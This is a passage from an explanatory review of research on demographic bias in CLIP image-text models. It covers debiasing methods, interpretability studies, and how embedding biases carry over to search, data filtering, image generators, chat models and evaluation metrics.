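Some of these changes are too small to mean much, but the rise in crime labels under Bias Prompts is large enough to matter. On FairFace with OpenAI's smaller model, the method cut the relative gender gap from 1.19 to 0.11, mostly by giving both men and women far more crime labels. The share of faces with a crime label rose from 8% to 28%. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the rates for the two groups rose from about 5% and 11% to about 27% and 30%. The relative racial gap also rose, from 1.81 to 2.95.

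With OpenAI's larger model, Bias Prompts raised the gender gap from 0.23 to 1.09 but lowered the racial gap from 5.28 to 0.98. Al Sahili and colleagues recommend testing a method on the exact model it will be used with, and their results strongly support this. They also write that debiasing reduces harm without eliminating it, which is hard to reconcile with the crime-label results under Bias Prompts.

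### Rotating instead of removing

*Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such side effects. Removing part of an embedding shortens it, and cosine similarity divides by length, which scales up whatever is left. In the numerical example, projection turns the "CEO" prompt into (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), whose length is 0.91, so its cosine with anything at right angles to the gender direction rises by about 10%. Gerych and colleagues prove that this happens to every association at right angles to the removed directions. Associations at other angles can rise or fall.

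This explains why cosines grow, but not why search results change. If only the query changes, its new length scales its cosines with all images by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking more likely changes because gender no longer contributes to the differences between scores. Race then accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences, and the racial make-up of the top 100 can become more uneven.

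Their alternative, Weighted Rotational Debiasing (WRING), replaces the removed part instead of deleting it. Let the columns of A be the embeddings of the groups themselves, such as the average man and the average woman, and let v_A be the part of the query v that lies in the space they span. The new query is

v − v_A + |v_A| · w

where w is a vector of length one in that space with the same cosine to every group. It points along A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**, with **1** a column of ones. For two group embeddings of equal length, w lies halfway between them. If the two faces in the example stand for the groups, "CEO" goes from cosines of 0.96 and 0.48 to 0.80 with each, and its length stays at one.

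Using the groups' own embeddings also affects the comparison with projection, because removing both embeddings removes what men's and women's faces have in common. In the example, removing only the difference between the faces leaves the query with 91% of its length, while removing both embeddings leaves 24%. Some of the side effects that Gerych and colleagues attribute to projection may come from removing too much.

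They tested WRING and projection on three CLIP models with FairFace, photographs of celebrities, pictures of dogs and pictures of clothing. For the photographs of people, the queries were So-B-IT words about appearance, behaviour and portrayal in the media. In each test, they debiased the queries for one attribute and measured how far the top results were from parity on another. They repeated each test on 100 resampled versions of the dataset. WRING changed the bias on the other attribute much less than projection did.

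But their measure is the absolute size of the change, so a fall in racial bias counts the same as a rise. The experiments show that projection has larger side effects, but they don't show that these are usually harmful. Gerych and colleagues write that projection has an unpredictable effect on bias and doesn't always increase it.

One experiment does show the direction of the changes. A CLIP model was debiased for gender and then used to label the hair colour of celebrities. The table gives the gaps in its accuracy between groups, in percentage points.

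| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.02 | 1.57 | 5.30 | 5.04 |
| Projection | 11.87 | 5.05 | 6.36 | 7.33 |
| WRING | 9.24 | 4.07 | 8.88 | 5.22 |

WRING reduced the gender gap more than projection and had smaller side effects for age and nose shape. For skin tone, it increased the gap more than three times as much as projection did. The proof that WRING leaves other associations unchanged applies only to attributes at right angles to the one being debiased, and it covers cosine similarities, not accuracy.

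If an auditor treats a single direction as gender and removes it, the resulting change doesn't measure gender alone. In FairFace, the directions for gender and race were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of at most 0.026, yet removing one can still change the search results for the other.

### Neurons inside the encoder

All these methods edit finished embeddings. Other researchers have looked for demographic associations in the parts of the encoder that produce them.

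An early study by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined single neurons, the units whose activations a network passes from layer to layer. It found neurons in one of OpenAI's CLIP models that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. In its account of the work, OpenAI also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

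The researchers found these associations by looking at which images in a dataset activated a neuron most and by generating artificial images that maximised its activation. Both methods show what a neuron responds to. OpenAI reports no experiment that switched the "Middle East" neuron off and checked whether Middle Eastern faces moved away from "terrorist", so the evidence for that neuron is correlational.

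They did intervene on the input for another neuron. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog made the model label it a piggy bank. Because this changes the picture rather than the neuron, other neurons that respond to dollar signs could have contributed.

Not every concept has its own neuron. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron and suggested that the information might be encoded as a direction. An auditor who finds no neuron for a stereotype therefore can't conclude that the model hasn't learned that stereotype.

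### Sparse features and celebrity faces

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions automatically. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each embedding as a sum of only some of them. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) rewrote CLIP embeddings of 768 numbers in terms of 6,144 features. They named features by comparing each direction with the CLIP embeddings of words, and 140 passed their checks, including "smile". Most features have no reliable name, so this approach can miss associations in them.

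Zaigrajew and colleagues then trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. The "bearded" feature was stronger, and the "glasses" feature modestly stronger, in photographs classified as male, while "blonde" was stronger in those classified as female. When they increased one feature at a time, converted the result back into a CLIP embedding, and ran the classifier again, its predictions shifted in the expected directions.

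This shows that the classifier uses those features, but the only examples are one photograph of a woman and one of a man. The classifier learned from celebrity photographs, so its link between blonde hair and women may come from them and not from CLIP. The experiment didn't test stereotyped words.

An auditor could increase the "bearded" feature and measure the change in similarity to "terrorist". Before any rescaling, that change equals the size of the increase times the dot product of the feature's direction with the prompt's embedding, so the experiment would only repeat a similarity score in another form. To learn whether a beard in a photograph changes the similarity, the auditor would have to change the photograph.

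### Four attention heads and the female doctors

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined individual attention heads in an OpenCLIP model. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several of these heads, which gather information from different parts of the picture. The model has 384 heads, and its final embedding is the sum of contributions from them and from other components, so a researcher can change one head's contribution without changing the rest.

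They used 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations. The original model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. It labelled 39.4% of male doctors as nurses and 37.2% as doctors. To find heads that might be responsible, they compared each head's average output for an occupation with text embeddings of that occupation and of demographic words such as "woman" and "elderly", which can show only a correlation.

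They then replaced the contribution of the four selected heads with its average over all photographs, so that it no longer varied with the photograph. They measured gender bias by Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in an occupation receive the same distribution of labels and 1 if gender and label are perfectly associated. The average V across occupations fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. When they did the same with four random heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times, V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

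The random control makes this more than a correlation, but it isn't quite fair, because only the four selected heads benefited from tuning. Yasser and colleagues selected them with thresholds that they had tuned, over 2,400 combinations, to minimise the same bias on the same photographs. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the fall in bias is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets. A test on new photographs would show how much the tuning contributed.

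A single head in the last layer accounted for most of the effect on doctors. Neutralising it alone raised the share of female doctors labelled correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%, and neutralising all four heads raised it to 29.6%, but the model still labelled 55.3% of them as nurses. Accuracy for photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model now mistook more nurses for doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat the method as a way to diagnose the bias rather than remove it.

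The same procedure didn't work for age. Neutralising three selected heads lowered the average V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, and V rose from 0.238 to 0.247 among security guards, the occupation with the largest age gap. The head that dominated the gender results was also one of the three selected for age, so calling it a "gender head" would repeat the mistake of naming a direction after the one attribute tested. The experiment also doesn't show what the head responds to in a photograph. If the female doctors in FACET wear scrubs more often than the male ones, the head could be responding to clothing.

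## From embedding scores to the behaviour of working systems

People who use systems built on CLIP see search results, photo labels, generated pictures or chatbot answers, not association scores. Each of these systems adds its own steps between CLIP's cosine similarities and what the user sees.

| Use | What CLIP contributes | What stands between the score and the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image search | The ranking | The make-up of the collection and the number of results shown |
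| Labelling from a fixed list | A similarity for each label | The competing labels and the probability threshold |
| Filtering training data | The similarity between a picture and its own caption | The cut-off, then the training of a new model |
| Text-to-image generation | Often the encoding of the prompt, sometimes the choice of training data | The generator's training, its random starting noise and any rewriting of prompts |
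| Chat models | Often the features of the picture | An adapter, a language model, further training and refusals |

### Search results

Image search turns embedding scores into results with almost no further processing. The So-B-IT audit was itself a search of FairFace, so its finding that "a photo of a homemaker" returns mostly Indian women already describes how a search behaves. A working search engine differs mainly in the collection it searches. If nine in ten executives in a picture library are men, an encoder with no gender association will still return mostly men for "executive".

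Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured how well an embedding score predicts search results. They used two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, a related model from Salesforce. One of their eight experiments had three steps:

1. They took 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. For each image they computed an effect size from its similarity to the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words in a lexicon of about 20,000.
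2. They used the image to search sentences such as "This is the word happy", took the nearest 500, and averaged the ratings that people had given those words for pleasantness.
3. They computed the rank correlation between the two numbers over the 1,000 images of each group.

Other experiments used text to search for pictures, or counted how often each group appeared in the results. Across 114 analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Of these, 42 were baselines that involved no bias, such as testing whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 averaged 0.82.

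Much of this agreement follows from the design. The search ranks sentences by the same cosines that produce the effect size, so if a face lies closer to pleasant words in general, both numbers rise. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the correlation differs between groups. When they used phrases naming a group to search for pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the correlation for BLIP-2 was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men. The two numbers therefore aren't identical, but they still aren't independent. The correlation was also just as high, at 0.84 and 0.87, in the baselines with no social groups. The experiment mainly shows that a small sample of cosines predicts a longer ranking by cosines, which is useful to an auditor who wants to avoid running the full search.

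Each correlation also uses images from only one group. It can show that Black women's faces with higher scores retrieve more pleasant words, but not how much less pleasant those words are than the ones White women's faces retrieve.

The claim that bias carries over more strongly in larger models rests mainly on two CLIP models. In the baseline, the smaller model had a correlation of 0.80 and the larger one up to 0.88. For White women's faces, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.88. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a higher correlation doesn't mean a larger bias, because a model's rankings can be very consistent even when the gap between groups is tiny. Ghate and colleagues also cite the earlier comparison of 131 CLIP models as evidence that bias grows with scale, although the number of parameters had no significant effect in that comparison.

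That comparison's title says that intrinsic bias "correlates with downstream performance", where performance means accuracy. The correlation therefore does not show whether models with higher bias scores treated groups less equally.

### Labels and thresholds

A labelling system compares the tested word with other words and may also require a minimum probability. Suppose a face from group A has a cosine similarity of 0.205 with "prisoner" and a face from group B has 0.199, while both have 0.240 with "lawmaker". With only these two labels and CLIP's maximum scale of 100, the probability of "prisoner" is 2.9% for the first face and 1.6% for the second.

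At a threshold of 4%, neither face receives the label "prisoner". At 2%, only the face from group A does, and at 0.5%, both do. The embeddings are the same in all three cases. OpenAI's labels for members of Congress changed with the threshold in the same way. An auditor who wants to know how a product treats people has to test it with the product's own label list and threshold.

### Filtering training data

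*Who's in and who's out?* examines a data filter with an absolute cut-off. The study took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a raw collection of web images and the text that websites attached to them. CommonPool is part of DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets. The study then applied DataComp's filter, which uses OpenAI's larger CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text. The filter keeps pairs that score above 0.243, which are the top 30%.

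To see whose pictures passed the filter, the study ran Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 of the pictures and used the roughly 11,000 in which the service found exactly one face. Pictures of people the service labelled male outnumbered those of people it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

The pass rates behind this change differed by only 3.8 percentage points. Calculated from the published figures, they were about 29% for the men's pictures and 25% for the women's. If the cosines in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations between the averages would produce those rates. An auditor who set a minimum effect size of 0.2 would have ignored this difference.

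The study also grouped the faces by race, using their nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space among photographs of people who had reported their race. Faces grouped as Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces, so the filter didn't simply favour majorities. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Pictures of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men of the same age, but the pattern reversed among people in their twenties and older.

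Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often if they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often if they also mentioned women. These results look like familiar associations, but they may also reflect differences in caption quality, because the filter compares each picture with its own caption. The study acknowledges that pictures of one group may come more often from websites that describe their images carefully.

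A fixed cut-off is also affected by factors that an association score cancels. For example, bad lighting lowers a face's similarity to both "friendly" and "unfriendly". An auditor who subtracts one score from the other removes most of this effect, but a filter with a fixed cut-off discards the badly lit picture.

LAION used the same kind of filter, with a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for its two-billion-pair collection. The captions that Girrbach and colleagues counted had already passed through OpenAI's CLIP, so part of their skew may come from that model and not from the web. OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP both place "terrorist" near Middle Eastern men, but these results aren't fully independent either, because OpenAI's model was used to filter OpenCLIP's training data.

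### Pictures made from text

Developers also use filtered collections to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and many generators use a CLIP text encoder to process the prompt. However, many steps separate an association score from a generated picture, and some of them have no counterpart in an association test.

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied prompts that name the person's gender. They asked four generators for "a realistic photograph of a man working as" each of 20 occupations, then repeated each request for a woman, using the same random starting noise. The generators nearly always drew the requested gender, but they more often showed the men doing the job and the women posing, smiling or looking at the camera. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80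 combinations of occupation and generator. When the prompt named no occupation, the differences in activity and head position disappeared.

A score that places "firefighter" nearer to men than to women measures how strongly the word is associated with each group. It doesn't predict what a woman firefighter will be doing in a generated picture. Image generators can also depict men and women differently without using CLIP to encode the prompt. On a measure of differences in activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects, the gap between men and women was 0.42 standard deviations for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a CLIP text encoder, and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ, which uses a different text encoder. The generators differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out some influence from CLIP.

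The four generators also differed in which occupations had the largest gaps, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. If one generator's results predict another's this poorly, a score from a separate encoder is unlikely to predict them better.

### Chat models and the second transfer study

In a chat model that accepts pictures, a small network called an adapter typically converts the image encoder's features into a form that the language model can use. *From Global to Local* tests whether a more biased CLIP model makes the resulting chat model more biased. It uses ten open CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. Each was connected to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and only the adapter was trained, always on the same data.

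Before adaptation, the study measured the skew of the top 1,000 FairFace images and how unevenly each model found the right captions for different groups. After adaptation, it measured how unevenly the complete system answered questions and wrote captions for different groups, and how strongly its answers and captions depended on gender or skin tone. Across the measures and attributes, none of the 28 correlations between the results before and after adaptation was significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). When a CLIP model did better on lighter-skinned people, the system built from it didn't reliably do so.

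| | Ghate and colleagues | *From Global to Local* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies in a correlation | Images or phrases within one model | Ten CLIP models |
| Bias before | Effect sizes for pleasantness or group | Skew in search and unequal caption retrieval |
| What counts as behaviour | Search results from the same embeddings | Answers and captions after adaptation |
| Result | 114 correlations, 0.83 on average | 28 correlations, 0.61 at most |

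The two studies' results are compatible. One study tests whether an image's score predicts what that image retrieves with unmodified embeddings, while the other tests whether differences between encoders remain after an adapter and a language model are added. A face's score could predict exactly what it retrieves in each of the ten CLIP models, even if the outputs of the ten finished systems didn't show which encoder was the most biased.

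With ten models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find a significant result only about three times in ten. The study is therefore better evidence against a strong, consistent link than against any link at all.

The measurement before adaptation may also be part of the problem. The study ranked 29 CLIP models by gender bias on a whole set of photographs and again on parts of it. The correlation with the overall ranking was 0.59 for watermarked pictures, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for pictures with guitars. The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on guitars. A score that depends so much on the subject of the photographs is unlikely to predict answers about a different collection.

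*From Global to Local* offers another explanation, that training an adapter for a fixed language model makes the encoders alike. The study computed the similarity between every pair of pictures in each model and compared these patterns across models. Average agreement rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after adaptation. The paper concludes that CLIP's original bias becomes largely irrelevant, which goes further than the evidence. Gender may account for little of the overall pattern, so two models can agree at 0.994 and still treat men and women differently. More importantly, a correlation across models can't detect a bias that all of them share. If all ten encoders passed on the same association between men and machines, every system would be biased and the correlation would be zero.

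### Refusals

Refusals by commercial chat models can hide bias from a test. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave such models prompts from four earlier benchmarks. Many of these prompts ask the model to guess a pictured person's job or character. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the prompts in each benchmark, and GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%. With so few answers left, comparing groups reveals little about bias.

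The researchers therefore stopped asking about the person in the photograph. They attached a FairFace photograph with a note such as "I've attached my photo", then asked the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. They counted refusals for five models and found none. The bias score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the outputs depend on the supposed user's gender or race. Across 20 models from 2025 or earlier, it averaged 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions.

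The stories provide the strongest evidence. GPT-4o, for instance, gave characters jobs such as mechanic for male users and nurse for female users. The explanations are less convincing. For each term, a second language model judged which group's explanation was more technical, using 100 images per group. Sixteen of the 20 models scored below 5 for gender, but chance alone would produce an average score of about 4 if the judge made 100 independent comparisons between a man's explanation and a woman's.

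| Model | Gender bias in stories | Racial bias in stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 47.8 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

The three LLaVA models start from the same CLIP image encoder and differ mainly in their language models, yet the smallest model's gender score is about twice that of the largest. An audit of the encoder would have given the same result for all three.

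Alternatively, the encoder may contribute no stereotype here. If it conveys only that the photograph shows a woman, the language model can still write a story about a nurse, drawing on what it learned about women from text.

Even among behavioural tests, a model's bias on one task poorly predicts its bias on another. Hirota and colleagues found correlations across models of only −0.11 to 0.21 between bias scores on different tasks. Within a single task, models with more gender bias also tended to have more racial bias, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.93.

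### CLIP as the measuring instrument

Researchers also use CLIP to judge pictures made by other systems. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) generated 3,660 five-second videos with OpenAI's Sora, in sets of 30. They embedded 20 frames from each video with CLIP and averaged the embeddings. They then ran the four-set association test with videos in place of words, using clips generated from prompts such as "love" and "murder" to represent pleasant and unpleasant.

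Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.54. European Americans scored as more pleasant than African Americans (effect size 1.13), and women as more pleasant than men (1.07). For 17 occupations, the gender scores correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men in those jobs in the United States.

These scores reflect both CLIP and Sora, and the effect size can't separate their contributions. If women score as pleasant, the reason may be that CLIP places women's faces near pleasant scenes. Sora may also have put women into its videos of "love" and "caress", and any competent encoder would then place those videos near the videos of women.

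Sun and colleagues checked CLIP's results against human counts of the men and the European Americans in each set of videos. Where CLIP showed a significant bias in an occupation or award, the human counts were skewed in the same direction. This check tests only the direction of the biases that CLIP detected, so it can't reveal any that CLIP missed.

People saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, but CLIP's effect size for gender was −0.04, which is close to zero. Sun and colleagues suspected that the doctors' clothing was responsible. They replaced the comparison videos of men and women with videos of male and female doctors, so that both groups wore medical clothing, and the effect size rose above 0.8. If clothing was the cause, it had shifted the original result towards women by about as much as the faces shifted it towards men.

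### Separating the two biases with human labels

For a visible attribute, the separation takes simple arithmetic. Let p be the true share of men in a generator's pictures. Suppose CLIP labels a share a of the men as men, and wrongly labels a share b of the women as men. The share of men that CLIP reports is

q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

A sample of pictures with human labels gives a, the share of men that CLIP labels as men, and b, the share of women it labels as men. If CLIP labels a share q of a generator's pictures as men, the true share is p = (q − b)/(a − b). For example, if a is 95%, b is 30% and CLIP labels 56% of the generator's engineers as men, the true share is 0.26/0.65, or 40%. The uncorrected figure would show a male majority even though most of the pictured engineers are women.

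The labelled sample has to contain the same kind of pictures as the set being measured. Error rates from plain portraits wouldn't have corrected the result for doctors, because the error came from what doctors wear. For a small set, it is easier to have people label every picture than to use CLIP.

Real photographs whose demographic make-up is known can serve the same purpose. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* presents a tool that generates 50 pictures for each of two descriptions, such as "woman" and "man", and uses CLIP to compare them with any phrase the user types. When Stable Diffusion 3 generated pictures of "Latino" and "Caucasian" people, CLIP scored the phrase for a male person as clearly closer to the Caucasian pictures. On FairFace photographs with equal numbers of men in both groups, the phrase was only slightly closer to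 the Caucasian ones. That slight difference comes from CLIP, so only the rest of the difference in the generated pictures can be evidence about the generator.

The tool's makers had checked CLIP's reliability with "beard", an easy case. When they tested "picture that shows a black person" on generated pictures that included no Black people, a dark silhouette scored highest. The tool displays the pictures next to the scores because a user who looks at them notices such an error at once.

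The tool also converts the scores into what it calls the probability of each description. It rescales each cosine to (1 + cosine)/2, averages the results for each group, and divides one group's average by the sum of both averages. Average cosines of 0.25 and 0.20, a very large gap for CLIP, give a "probability" of 51%, so a value near one half does not show that a phrase is neutral.

### A direction made of named concepts

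Chakraborty and colleagues kept the idea of a direction but didn't build it from CLIP's embeddings. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, covering between 533 and 599 concepts per generator, such as whether the person is looking at the camera. Other models detected objects and body positions. Each picture thus became a list of numbers z with a name for every entry. To score one occupation, they standardised the entries and took the average difference δ between women's and men's pictures in all the other occupations. The score is

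z · δ/|δ|

This is the same projection onto the difference between group averages as in a CLIP audit, except that an auditor can see which concepts produced it. CLIP only checked whether a picture showed the requested gender. According to the paper's supplement, Gemini did even that check for the final results, but the two models agreed on at least 94% of images.

Measuring named concepts separately can also reveal bias that any single direction could hide. One method for reducing bias lowered the average gap on Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 0.42 to 0.02. But when Chakraborty and colleagues added up the absolute occupation-dependent gaps across concepts, the total had risen to 129% of the original. The method had reversed some gaps, so positive and negative gaps cancelled out in the projection. The same could happen with a direction in CLIP's space, where the reversal would be hard to see because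 the coordinates have no names.

Replacing CLIP with Gemini still leaves the measuring model's own bias in the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about 800 pictures, and the main gaps had the same direction under both models but differed in size. Gemini labelled women as "performing a task" 6 percentage points less often than men, while Claude did so 19 points less often. Two models can also share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels.

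### When the instrument chooses the winner

CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a caption fits a picture, is based on CLIP's cosine. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, kept the picture fixed and changed one adjective in the caption. Compared with neutral wording, "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. Most of the pictures showed objects, such as a bed, rather than faces. If the cosine starts at 0.25, a 7% fall lowers it by 0.0175, which at CLIP's maximum scale divides the odds of a match by almost 6.

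People rarely saw such a difference. Three annotators judged 480 pairs whose versions differed in an adjective or in a change to the picture, and a majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of the pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues link the effect to pleasantness. They built a direction in CLIP's text space from positive and negative adjectives, and an adjective's position on it correlated at about 0.7 with its effect on the score. Typicality could be another reason, because "cheap" raised CLIPScore by about 2% and "expensive" lowered it by about 6%, which makes more sense if CLIP has learned that most furniture in everyday photographs is ordinary. Similarly, a bed in a photograph may look more like the beds that captions call American. Either way, the score depends on something the annotators didn't count as a caption error.

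This matters most when developers use such a score to choose between systems or train them. In about 16% of comparisons in tests by Agarwal and colleagues, cultural adjectives reversed the order of two captioning systems that were 0.7% apart. The same problem would arise with generated pictures of people. If CLIP places "CEO" nearer to men, a picture of a man will tend to score higher for the prompt "a photo of a CEO" than an equally good picture of a woman. A developer who picks the highest-scoring generator then favours the one that draws more men, so CLIP's bias affects the product even if the generator doesn't use CLIP.
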